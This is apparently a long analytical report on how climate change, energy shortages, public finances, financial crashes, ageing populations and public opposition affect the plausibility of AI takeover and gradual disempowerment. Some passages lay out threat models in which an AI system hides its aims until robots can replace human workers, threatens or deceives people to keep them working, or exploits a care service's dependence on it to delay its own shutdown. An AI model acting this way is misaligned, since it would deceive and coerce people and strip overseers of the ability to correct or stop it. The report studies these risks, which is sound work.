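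Most of the worst effects of climate change would develop more slowly than a shortage of memory chips. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes how rising seas, crop failures and extreme heat could make some regions uninhabitable and displace large numbers of people. Past certain tipping points, warming reinforces itself, for example when thawing permafrost releases more greenhouse gases. But the dieback of the Amazon rainforest would take decades or even more than a century, as *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. The dieback would also dry out a region whose hydropower supplies half of Brazil's electricity, so climate change could eventually become an energy problem.

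Most research on AI and the environment studies how AI affects the climate, rather than the reverse. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) is one example. *Expert Assessment* (2025) goes beyond AI's direct use of resources to cover the harm it could do to climate, biodiversity and fresh water once people have built it into farming, industry and other systems. Under the coding rule, the environment usually counts as an effect in such work.

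Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, come closer to a full causal account. An existential risk factor is something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or makes people less able to respond. They claim that AI can be such a factor for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Their graph links today's AI to the sources of existential risk through cybersecurity, social media, relations between states, and relations among companies, governments and citizens.

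Two of the arrows lead to climate catastrophe, one from the carbon released by training large models and the other from misinformation. Recommendation algorithms that promote misleading content make it harder for the public and politicians to agree on what to do about the climate. The misinformation arrow seems more important, though it is harder to measure. The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, but that would still be only about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector.

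Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also use the graph to suggest what to study first. Tension between states affects five of their six sources of risk, including unaligned AI. They admit that counting arrows is crude, because the graph doesn't show how strong each one is. The graph also has no arrow from climate change back to AI.

Other works briefly supply that arrow. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that climate change could increase conflict over resources such as water, or encourage the reckless development of new technologies. Worse relations between countries would then intensify technological competition and raise the risk from AI. Combined with the graph by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, this makes a loop in which misinformation spread by AI weakens climate policy, a hotter world strains relations between states, and strained relations make the AI race more dangerous.

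*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) describes a similar loop within a country. Biased AI decisions about important matters slowly erode trust in institutions, and a climate-related shock, such as a jump in food prices, turns the resulting resentment into unrest. The paper's example is Syria, where a severe drought may have contributed to the 2011 uprising. That example supports the link between drought and unrest, but it didn't involve AI.

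The most direct route from the environment to a failure of AI appears in *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a framework for building strategic scenarios. It labels each crisis with the field where the main breakdown happens, followed by the pressures that make the breakdown worse. One of its examples is written

Crisis({Org}, {Env, Tech, Health})

In this crisis, environmental, technological and humanitarian emergencies happen at the same time, and organisations fail to coordinate because the algorithms managing their disaster response make bad decisions. A flood or heatwave would count as a driver here, since the same algorithms might have worked well enough in calmer conditions.

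None of these works estimates how much climate change adds to the risk from AI. Even the simpler question of how much it adds to catastrophic risk in general is unsettled. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues write that many people call climate change an imminent threat to humanity, but that there is no way to verify such claims. They instead propose a framework for studying the indirect effects of climate change.

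### A takeover within a few years

For a fast takeover, timing matters more than the total supply of energy. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will train the leading models of 2028 are already under construction. A new obstacle in 2027 would come too late to prevent a takeover in early 2028, when *AI 2027* places it, but could delay one in 2030. The memory shortage and the grid queues are already slowing construction, but METR still measured faster progress at Anthropic.

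A delay reduces the risk only if people use the extra time, as the inspectors did in the second telling of the invented story. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shortage halves the growth of compute until 2030, and that the delay would make a takeover by 2030 a third less likely. By the formula for omitted drivers, including the shortage lowers the estimate by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. These numbers are invented, but a shortage would have to be much more likely, or reduce the risk much more, to make a plausible takeover implausible. If the shortage also made companies cut safety research or governments start a secret race, the reduction could disappear.

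Physical dependence on people may limit an AI takeover more than scarcity does. An AI system that took control in 2028 would still need people to run power stations, repair transformers and make chips, and grid operators could cut off a data centre they knew to be dangerous. This makes an immediate takeover by force less plausible, but it is less reassuring about a system that hides its aims until robots can do that work, or one that keeps people working by threatening or deceiving them.

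Climate change hardly affects this pathway. A heatwave could shut a data centre for a week, but a few years of gradual warming would not change who wins a race that ends in 2030.

### Disempowerment over decades

Energy shortages are a weaker obstacle to gradual disempowerment, because twenty years is long enough to build grids, turbine factories and memory plants. The IEA says data-centre demand could exceed its central projection after 2030, once investment has eased today's bottlenecks. Until then, scarce compute could protect some jobs, as in GO-Science's *Augmented Growth*, because companies have less reason to replace employees with AI systems that are expensive to run. That protection would not last if the energy needed for each task kept falling.

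Climate change matters more on this timescale, mostly because it could speed up the handover of decisions to AI. A government that faces a major flood, a failed harvest and a wave of refugees in the same year has a strong reason to let AI allocate food, direct rescue services and ration electricity. If it also loses the staff who used to do this, it may be unable to take the decisions back when the emergency ends. Rising oceans play a similar part in Carlsmith's argument, but in the scenario described here people could lose influence even if the system worked exactly as intended.

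But severe climate damage could also slow disempowerment. Advanced chips depend on a long supply chain with few producers at several stages, and repeated disasters or wars could break it. A lasting collapse of chip production would slow disempowerment far more than any wait for a grid connection, but it would probably come with famines and conflicts that were themselves catastrophes.

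## Would strained public finances or a financial crash change how plausible the pathways look?

Strained public finances make gradual disempowerment somewhat more plausible, because a government short of funds has more reason to hand work to AI and less money to spend on people who lose their jobs. A financial crash could delay a fast takeover, but it could also make one more likely if AI companies cut their safety work to survive. Both forces are rare in the six threat models coded above.

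### Taxes on work

Governments in rich countries raise roughly two fifths of their tax revenue from people's work. In the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, social security contributions made up 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). VAT brought in 20.5% and corporate income tax 11.9%. Some income tax comes from pensions, dividends and rent, but a breakdown by the OECD (2025) shows that wages supplied at least 60% of it in 24 of the 29 countries with data. If 70% is typical, and if all social contributions count as taxes on work, the total is

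25.5% + 0.7 × 23.7% ≈ 42% of revenue

If labour income fell by a tenth and nothing replaced it, a government would lose about 4% of its revenue, or 1.4% of GDP. But when AI takes over a job, much of the money once paid in wages goes to the owner of the AI, and the government can still tax it, usually at a lower rate. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average rate in the European Union at 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. At those rates, every €100 that moves from wages to profits costs the government €17.40.

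The loss is larger if the profits go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines which taxes could still reach them. Many recent proposals would tax AI use, for example by the token, the small unit of text that companies use to measure it. One critic, Dave Friedman, objects that AI companies decide what counts as a token. The price of a token has also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed tax would soon either be prohibitively high or raise almost nothing.

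Bastani and colleagues also model what automation does to a government's deficit, leaving out interest on its debts. With their figures for the EU, and everything measured as a share of the economy, the result is

change in deficit = 1.196 × change in spending on public services − 0.174 × change in labour's share

The 0.174 is the gap between the two tax rates. The 1.196 includes the consumption tax that the government loses when public services replace private spending. In the main scenario, AI and other capital take over a further 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. This lowers labour's share of income by about 4.5 percentage points, and that fall accounts for nearly all of the increase in the deficit.

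| Extra tasks automated, private sector / public services | Deficit if services grow with demand | Deficit if services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | +0.17 points | −0.31 points |
| 5% / 2.5% | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| 5% / 5% | +0.92 points | −1.78 points |
| 10% / 5% | +1.77 points | −3.11 points |

No government goes bankrupt in any of these scenarios. In the main one, the economy grows by 12% while the deficit rises by less than one percentage point, about two thirds of the increase the EU expects from ageing by 2070. If the government keeps public services as they are, automation improves its budget. But the model assumes that everyone who loses a task to AI finds other work, so it leaves out the cost of mass unemployment.

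Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a more extreme future in which machines can do almost all work. If capital receives a share α of everything the economy produces, workers receive 1 − α. A tax on their income at rate τ then raises

labour tax revenue / output = τ × (1 − α)

Even a 100% tax on labor income couldn't raise more than labor's share of output, which approaches zero as capital's share approaches one. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely on consumption taxes. If autonomous AI systems later used much of what they produced for purposes that involved no human consumption, those taxes would fail too. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in a simple version of the model.

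The latest American figures suggest income is moving in this direction. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year their share falls below half since records began in 1929. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) also reports a record low, using a different measure.

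But most of the decline happened before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts labour's share of nonfarm business income at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026. The share had already been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, because profits can grow faster than wages.

Governments have so far adapted their taxes to economic change. Tax revenue in the average OECD country reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments responded to earlier economic shifts, sometimes belatedly, by introducing modern income taxes and later VAT. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks fears for the tax base are overstated and advises governments not to change taxes on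 the assumption that labour income will fall. Yet governments still rely heavily on taxing wages. Taxes across the OECD took 35.1% of the cost of employing a single person on an average wage in 2025, the highest share since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

A shrinking tax base matters most in gradual pathways, after people lose their jobs and before they lose their political influence. It speeds up these pathways by leaving less money to support the unemployed. The arithmetic behind the shrinking tax base is solid for moderate automation, but there is little evidence that governments would fail to find other taxes. A deficit one or two points larger would hardly matter in a takeover by 2030.

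### States that live on AI

A government that succeeds in taxing AI may have less reason to care about its citizens. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies with large incomes from AI will no longer rely on people for revenue. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. It also needs their cooperation, since they can strike, emigrate or hide their income. If AI does the work and a few AI companies pay most of the taxes, schools no longer earn back their cost through their former pupils' taxes. Voters may still insist on schools, but the government loses its financial reason to provide them.

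Drago and Laine compare this to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. According to the theory of the resource curse, ordinary people in such states end up worse off than those in similar countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the stakes to be far higher with AI, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, whereas sufficiently capable AI could replace them too. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

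Oil doesn't reliably make governments neglect or oppress people, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, saving much of the oil income in a public fund. Venezuela held competitive elections for about four decades while oil paid for much of its government, and became authoritarian only later. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, commenting on the forum LessWrong, rejects the standard account of the resource curse and says Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to compare usefully. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, because a badly governed country attracts few other industries, which leaves oil as a larger share of its economy.

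Norway's example is only partly reassuring about AI, because its government has always depended on its citizens' work and taxes. But the intelligence curse requires AI that can do nearly every job and still obeys its owners. If AI that capable didn't obey them, people might lose control of it before the curse had time to develop.

Consumption taxes alone wouldn't restore people's bargaining power. If people live on government benefits, a tax on their spending takes back part of what the government paid them, and the rest of the revenue has to come from whoever owns the AI. Ownership may therefore matter more than the choice of tax. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give people a broad stake in AI companies. Citizens who owned shares would have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget, although a government that no longer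 needed them could still confiscate the shares.

The intelligence curse would act late in a gradual pathway, when people have lost most of their economic value and need political power to protect themselves. It would make disempowerment more likely and harder to reverse. The evidence for this is weak, consisting of a plausible argument about incentives and a disputed analogy with oil.

### AI companies' debts

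Few governments depend on taxes from AI yet, but the world economy already depends on investment in AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. If the developer fails, the chip company loses its investment and a customer, and its lenders may lose money too.

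The Bank of England estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The total including chip manufacturers and data-centre operators exceeds the borrowing of some large governments, including Britain's.

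Borrowing to fund AI can also strain public finances before AI replaces any workers. The Bank thinks this demand for capital may be pushing up global interest rates, which makes government debt more expensive. Several advanced economies are paying close to the highest rates in two decades. AI is only one possible cause, and in Britain the Bank mainly blames energy prices and resilient growth.

The Bank is warning of a vulnerability and does not forecast a crash. It considers the British financial system resilient, and recent trouble in French government bonds has had little effect on other markets. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported in December 2025 that today's AI companies also differ from those of the dotcom bubble in having positive cash flows. Those cash flows are less reassuring if the companies pay for more of their expansion with debt.

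### Citrini's crisis of 2028

A crash could also happen because AI works as well as investors hope. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Its preface, reposted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The story runs as follows:

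1. AI agents become good enough to replace large numbers of white-collar workers.
2. Those workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and have more reason to cut costs.
3. Borrowers struggle, and losses appear in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.
4. The crisis threatens the $13 trillion market for home mortgages, because many borrowers had counted on white-collar salaries.

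Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes a scenario in which, by June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The danger comes from credit and demand, not from anyone losing control of an AI system. Most of the threat models treat credit and demand as background.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the essay contributed to a fall in share prices that week, though investors had been nervous about AI for months. This would be a small example of Jedlička's point that beliefs can affect events.

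Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities used current economic data to dispute the scenario (Fortune, 2026). It can also be disputed on theoretical grounds, because total demand doesn't have to fall when a company saves money by replacing its staff. The company can cut its prices, which leaves customers with more to spend elsewhere, or keep the savings as profit, which its owners can spend or invest. Citrini's spiral therefore depends on further conditions, such as owners who save most of the gains and a government that does too little to replace the lost spending.

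In the model by Bastani and colleagues, automation lowers wages if the amount of capital is fixed but raises them if enough new investment flows in. The model can't settle whether job losses would spiral, because it rules this out by assuming full employment. The labour market doesn't yet resemble Citrini's story. In December 2026, International Business Times reported that weekly claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in decades, which is evidence against a crisis already under way but not against one in 2028.

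### What a crash would do to AI development

A crash would slow the construction of new data centres much more than work at existing ones. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $305 billion of bonds could pay for about three tenths of it. Suppose the technology companies could no longer sell any bonds and cut their purchases of chips by the same three tenths. If the world's computing power for AI would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, it would still roughly double:

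1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.05

A severe crash would also reduce the companies' own income, and they might almost stop buying chips. The chips they already had would keep working, however. After the dotcom crash, other companies could cheaply buy the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid. An AI company with enough cash could do the same with a failed rival's data centres.

A downturn has different effects in the GO-Science and CFG scenarios. It barely slows AI in *Slow Burn* but helps to stop the growth of AI models in *Plateau*. Both effects are assumptions, so the scenarios show what a crash might do but not which effect is more likely.

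Safety research is an obvious target for cuts because it brings in little revenue and the harm from neglecting it may come years later. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team during job cuts in 2023, although it kept other staff working on responsible AI. But if safety research uses as little computing power as it does in the economic models above, ending it wouldn't save a company in serious trouble, and business customers may refuse to buy a model they don't trust.

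A crash would probably leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI, since those with profitable businesses elsewhere could outlast those that depend on investors. As with a shortage of chips, having fewer companies would make it easier to seize power but could also make it easier to check compliance with a treaty. Much would depend on any government rescue, since a government could demand outside inspections in return for its money or become a part-owner with an interest in rapid growth.

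A crash would therefore affect two steps of a fast pathway. It would delay the training of more capable systems, which would lower the risk, but it might also weaken the testing of those systems, which would raise it. If the delay cut the risk by a third and the weaker testing raised it by half, the two effects would cancel out. There is good evidence that AI companies' debts are large enough to matter, but very little about what the companies would do if lenders stopped lending.

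### Governments short of money

Governments would enter an AI crisis with little room to borrow. The Bank of England warns that public debt is still rising relative to GDP around the world, which reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. But the measures a government might need to fund vary enormously in cost.

Oversight is cheap. A hypothetical inspectorate with 2,000 specialists, at $500,000 each including equipment, would cost $1 billion a year, or about 0.003% of the American economy. By comparison, a hypothetical programme paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or more than 9% of the economy. A lack of money therefore seems a poor explanation for weak oversight. A small agency can still lose funding when a government cuts every budget, because few voters would notice its absence.

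Income support is much more vulnerable, partly because labour income is the main source of funding for social protection in most countries, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026). Mass unemployment would therefore reduce the money for benefits just as more people needed them. A government could balance its budget by letting benefits grow more slowly than the economy. Bastani and colleagues find that this would more than offset the extra deficit in every EU scenario they model. But people who depended on benefits would then fall further behind, which could lead to the kind of unrest that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe.

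The cost of an emergency is harder to predict. After a large cyberattack, a government might have to repair power grids, support hospitals and guarantee bank deposits at the same time. A country that could borrow cheaply would recover sooner, and in accumulative scenarios a slow recovery leaves society more exposed to the next shock.

Governments may also adopt AI faster to save money, but the table above suggests that the savings depend on what happens to public services. When services grow with demand, automating them as quickly as the private sector leaves the deficit slightly larger than in the main scenario (0.92 points instead of 0.87), because the government also loses taxes on its own employees' wages. Automation saves money in the model only if spending on services shrinks as a share of the economy. In the main scenario, services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit,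 but they would have to grow by 11.3% to keep up with demand. Governments that expected AI to pay for all of that growth might respond to the shortfall by automating more jobs.

*AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* reports that governments are proceeding cautiously with AI in social programmes, using it mainly to answer questions, process paperwork and detect fraud. It is unknown whether they would stay cautious in a debt crisis. If they didn't, fiscal strain would speed up the step where officials give AI systems more authority, in both fast and gradual pathways. This would be hardest to reverse where a government had also dismissed the people who used to do the work. It could switch off a faulty benefits system in an afternoon, but it might need years to hire and train enough staff to replace it.

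## Would ageing and shrinking populations change how plausible the pathways look?

Ageing and shrinking populations make almost no difference to the plausibility of an AI takeover within five years. Over thirty years they could make some countries more dependent on AI and less able to switch off a dangerous system, though cheaper and better AI would probably have much the same effect by itself.

### How fast populations are ageing

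Without immigration, a population eventually shrinks if women have fewer than about 2.1 children on average. More than half of all countries are below that level, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas. The UN projects that the share of people aged 65 or over in those places will nearly double, from 17% in 2024 to 33% in 2054.

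The table adds birth rates from MacroMicro's *Demography is destiny*, median ages from Global Issues' *The Worldwide Demographic Ageing Transformation* (2025) and Inter Press Service, and working-age projections from the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*. The current figures for South Korea come from StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of South Korea* (2026). Working age here means 20 to 64.

| Place | Births per woman | Projections |
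|---|---|---|
| China | About 1 | Population falls by 204 million between 2024 and 2054; median age reaches at least 50 by 2050 |
| Japan | 1.2 | Population falls by 21 million between 2024 and 2054; median age rises from about 50 to 53 by 2050; working-age population falls by over 30% in four decades |
| South Korea | 0.76 | Median age rises from 46 to 57 by 2050; number of over-65s per 100 people of working age rises by almost 50 |
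| Europe | Mostly 1.4 to 1.6 | Italy's median age rises from about 50 to 53 by 2050; Spain's working-age population falls by over 30% in four decades; Germany's total population changes little by 2054 |
| United States | 1.4 to 1.6 is typical of the Americas | Population is still growing in 2054, mainly through immigration |

Projections of the adult population are fairly reliable for the next twenty years but less certain after that. The UN expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue, according to a Russian news report on their study, АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026).

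### Robots in place of missing workers

The best evidence that ageing speeds up automation comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the expected change, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. Their main equation is, in words,

yearly increase in robots per thousand industrial workers = β × ageing + controls + error

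The controls include region, income, population, schooling and initial age structure. The estimate of β is 0.73, so a country whose ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points added about 0.07 more robots per thousand workers each year. Over the whole period, that is about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries.

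Robots and ageing could also go together if countries with many robots attracted fewer young immigrants, which would make their workforces older. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, and β hardly changed (0.78). They also found that current and future ageing predicted the use of robots but past ageing did not, which is consistent with companies responding to a shortage of workers or preparing for one.

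It is less clear that the result applies to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain it by the scarcity of middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. Older workers are more likely to have office and service jobs, and ageing had no effect on the use of computers. Today's AI mostly does office work. By the same logic, an older workforce might even weaken the incentive to automate offices, because office workers would be relatively plentiful. They stop being plentiful once they retire, but the study is about the mix of ages in the workforce and provides little evidence about a workforce that is shrinking at every age.

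Immigration could fill some of the gaps in the workforce, but Chamie (2026), in *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic*, observes that governments are reluctant to use it, partly because of worries about culture, ethnic composition, jobs and wages. Two older studies cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employers automate more when fewer immigrants come. When the United States shut out temporary farm workers from Mexico, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. In the 1980s, metal and equipment factories automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants. Restrictions on immigration could therefore speed up automation even where the population is fairly young.

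### Care that is hard to withdraw

Japan already has at least one person aged 65 or over for every two of working age, and the IMF's *Baby bust* (2024) projects that nearly 20 economies will have passed that ratio by 2050. In countries whose populations have peaked, the UN expects the number of people aged 80 or over to rise from 85 million in 2024 to 267 million in 2100. The UN advises these countries to strengthen long-term care and to use robotics, automation and AI to make workers more productive.

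Suppose in 2050 an AI system watches over 10,000 old people who live alone in one district. It orders their medicines and sends the few remaining carers to whoever needs them most. Inspectors then discover that the model behind it has hidden aims. A bank that used the same model could close for a week, but the district has too few carers to visit everyone without the system, and people could die within days of a shutdown. Officials would have a strong reason to delay the shutdown, which would give the model more time to act.

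Ageing makes a shutdown much harder only if care depends on the same advanced models that people might need to switch off. An old, thoroughly tested model may be good enough to schedule the district's visits, and a ban on the newest models would leave it running. This is a guess based on population figures, since no country yet relies on AI for care to anything like this extent.

### Soldiers and revolt

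South Korea has 1.34 million men aged 20 to 24 but only 0.64 million boys under five. An army that depends on conscripts will have fewer of them, and could use autonomous weapons to make up the shortfall. These weapons could make it easier to seize power by replacing soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. A misaligned AI system could also take them over. But countries with plenty of young people want autonomous weapons too, because they can be cheap and fast, so a shortage of recruits only adds to existing demand.

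A population with fewer young people may also be less able to revolt. Pensioners can't strike, and few of them would fight the police. Organised resistance would then be less able to hold back AI, but an older and calmer society might avoid the riots and coups that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe.

Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work but can still vote. This is mild evidence against the idea that governments neglect anyone whose labour they don't need. It is only mild because today's governments still need the workers whose taxes fund the pensions, and those workers expect to retire one day.

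### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In many models of economic growth, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, and a larger population discovers more of them. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out what happens in these models if the population shrinks. In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people, which falls at a constant rate η:

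growth rate of knowledge at time t = g × e^(−ηt)

Here g is today's growth rate. Growth slows towards zero, and if income grows at the same rate as knowledge, it levels off at

final income per person = present income × e^(g/η)

If income per person initially grows 1% a year and the population shrinks 1% a year, incomes level off at about 2.7 times today's while the population dwindles. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. In a version where new ideas become harder to find, final income is only 60% to 90% higher than today's.

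A government that feared this kind of stagnation would have reason to value AI that can do research, and perhaps to oppose a treaty that slowed its development. Jones acknowledges that AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising even with a declining population.

But the effect takes decades to become large. With one of Jones's sets of values for the second version, growth falls from 1% a year to 0.83% after five years and 0.42% after thirty. Most of that slowdown happens because ideas get harder to find. Even with a constant population, growth would fall to 0.87% after five years and 0.53% after thirty.

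AI could also make up for the missing researchers fairly easily. A population that shrinks by 1% a year loses about a quarter of its people in thirty years. If AI multiplies research labour across science by anything close to the tenfold that Cotra estimates for Anthropic, a shortage of human researchers will matter very little.

### Five years or thirty

South Korea is a good test of how quickly population change can matter, because it is ageing faster than almost any other country. The table starts with South Korea's 2026 population by age, from StatisticsTimes, and moves each age group forward in time, ignoring deaths and migration. The last row also assumes that births stay at about 250,000 a year.

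| Years after 2026 | People aged 20 to 64 | Change | Men aged 20 to 24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1 million | – | 1.34 million | – |
| 5 | 31.4 million | −5% | 1.21 million | −10% |
| 10 | 29.3 million | −12% | 1.14 million | −15% |
| 20 | 24.0 million | −28% | 0.64 million | −53% |
| 30 | 19.5 million | −41% | 0.64 million | −52% |

Even here, the working-age population falls by only about 5% in five years. Across the OECD it will fall by 13% over four decades, or less than 2% every five years at a steady rate, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). If a forecaster doubles the probability of a takeover by 2031 after a year of AI news, population decline can't be the reason. Forecasters also know almost exactly how many adults there will be in 2031, so they have only one state of this driver to consider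 when they apply the law of total probability.

Existing differences between countries can still affect a fast scenario. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, and the United States had 8.4. An AI system that needed machines to replace the people who run its power stations and chip factories might find more of those machines in an older country.

Over thirty years, an ageing and shrinking population could make it harder for people to take work back from AI. An employer that has replaced its clerks with AI can try to rehire them a year later, but if it used AI because there was nobody to hire, and young people never learned the work, it will have no trained workers to turn to. The shortage of workers also makes public debt harder to manage, which gives governments another reason to automate.

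The same shortage could make the handover less noticeable. When AI fills a vacant post, nobody loses a job, so there may be less of the anger that leads to protests and new laws. Ageing would then make pathways that depend on mass unemployment less plausible, but it would strengthen the case for those in which people hand over control without much opposition.

How much ageing and shrinking populations add to the risk depends on how good AI becomes. If AI soon does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, young countries will depend on it as much as old ones. If it stays unreliable, even a country desperate for workers can't use it for much. Ageing makes the most difference between these extremes, when AI is good enough to run a care service or a tax office but employers would still prefer to hire people if they could find them.

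### Should the scenarios include population?

None of the six threat models coded above uses an ageing or shrinking population as a driver. Among the think-tank and government scenarios, the only clear case is CFG's *Decentralised mayhem*, in which governments with ageing populations refuse to restrict freely available AI models.

Leaving population out is reasonable in *AI 2027*, where the decisive events are over within about three years. It also makes little difference to Kasirzadeh's scenario, even though it runs to 2040. AI and other automation eliminate nearly 40% of jobs in that scenario. At the OECD's rate, the working-age population would shrink by only about 5% by 2040, which would offset a small part of those losses.

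Leaving out population is harder to defend in accounts of gradual disempowerment that cover several decades. In these accounts, the outcome depends on whether people could take back decisions they had handed to AI, which depends partly on how many people still know how to do the work. Including population would probably change the overall estimated probability of disempowerment only slightly. It would have more effect on where the process is expected to start, since Japan and South Korea are likely to run short of workers well before the United States does.

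## Would public opposition and loss of legitimacy change how plausible the pathways look?

Public opposition makes gradual disempowerment somewhat less plausible, because that pathway depends on people accepting AI in workplaces and public services. It hardly changes how plausible a takeover by early 2028 is, because most of the American data centres due in 2027 are already under construction. So far, opponents have delayed a small share of data centres and restricted AI in a few occupations, but they don't appear to have slowed the training of any model. If people stop accepting their governments as well as AI, opposition could even speed up both pathways.

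### Three kinds of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the acceptance by those affected that an institution has the right to rule or that a technology may be used. AI, AI companies and governments can each lose it separately, and each loss affects a different step of a pathway:

- **AI.** People who don't accept the technology may refuse to use it or to have a data centre nearby. This affects how much computing power companies can build and how much work people hand over.
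- **AI companies.** Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still deny that its maker should decide which models are safe. This leads to demands for licences, inspections or public ownership, which would affect how companies train and release models.
- **Governments.** People who don't accept a government may ignore its rules on AI or its orders in an emergency. This matters most after something has gone wrong, for example when officials tell every company to switch off a dangerous model.

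American polls suggest that trust in all three is low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected the opposite. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. But people can doubt a government's competence on one subject and still obey its laws, so the 63% figure is only weak evidence of lost legitimacy.

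### What Americans want, and what they do

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54% of them chose "too fast". In the Quinnipiac poll, also from September, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. When asked about companies developing powerful systems, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

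In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though few of them may have had an AI takeover in mind. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Concern about extinction is also becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. The liberal figure has since risen to 61%, while the conservative figure has barely changed. If this continues, restrictions on AI might last only until the other party wins an election.

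Distrust hasn't led many people to refuse AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that about one American adult in four now uses a chatbot every day, although more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. Some users may have little choice, since employers often decide which tools their staff use.

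### Data centres

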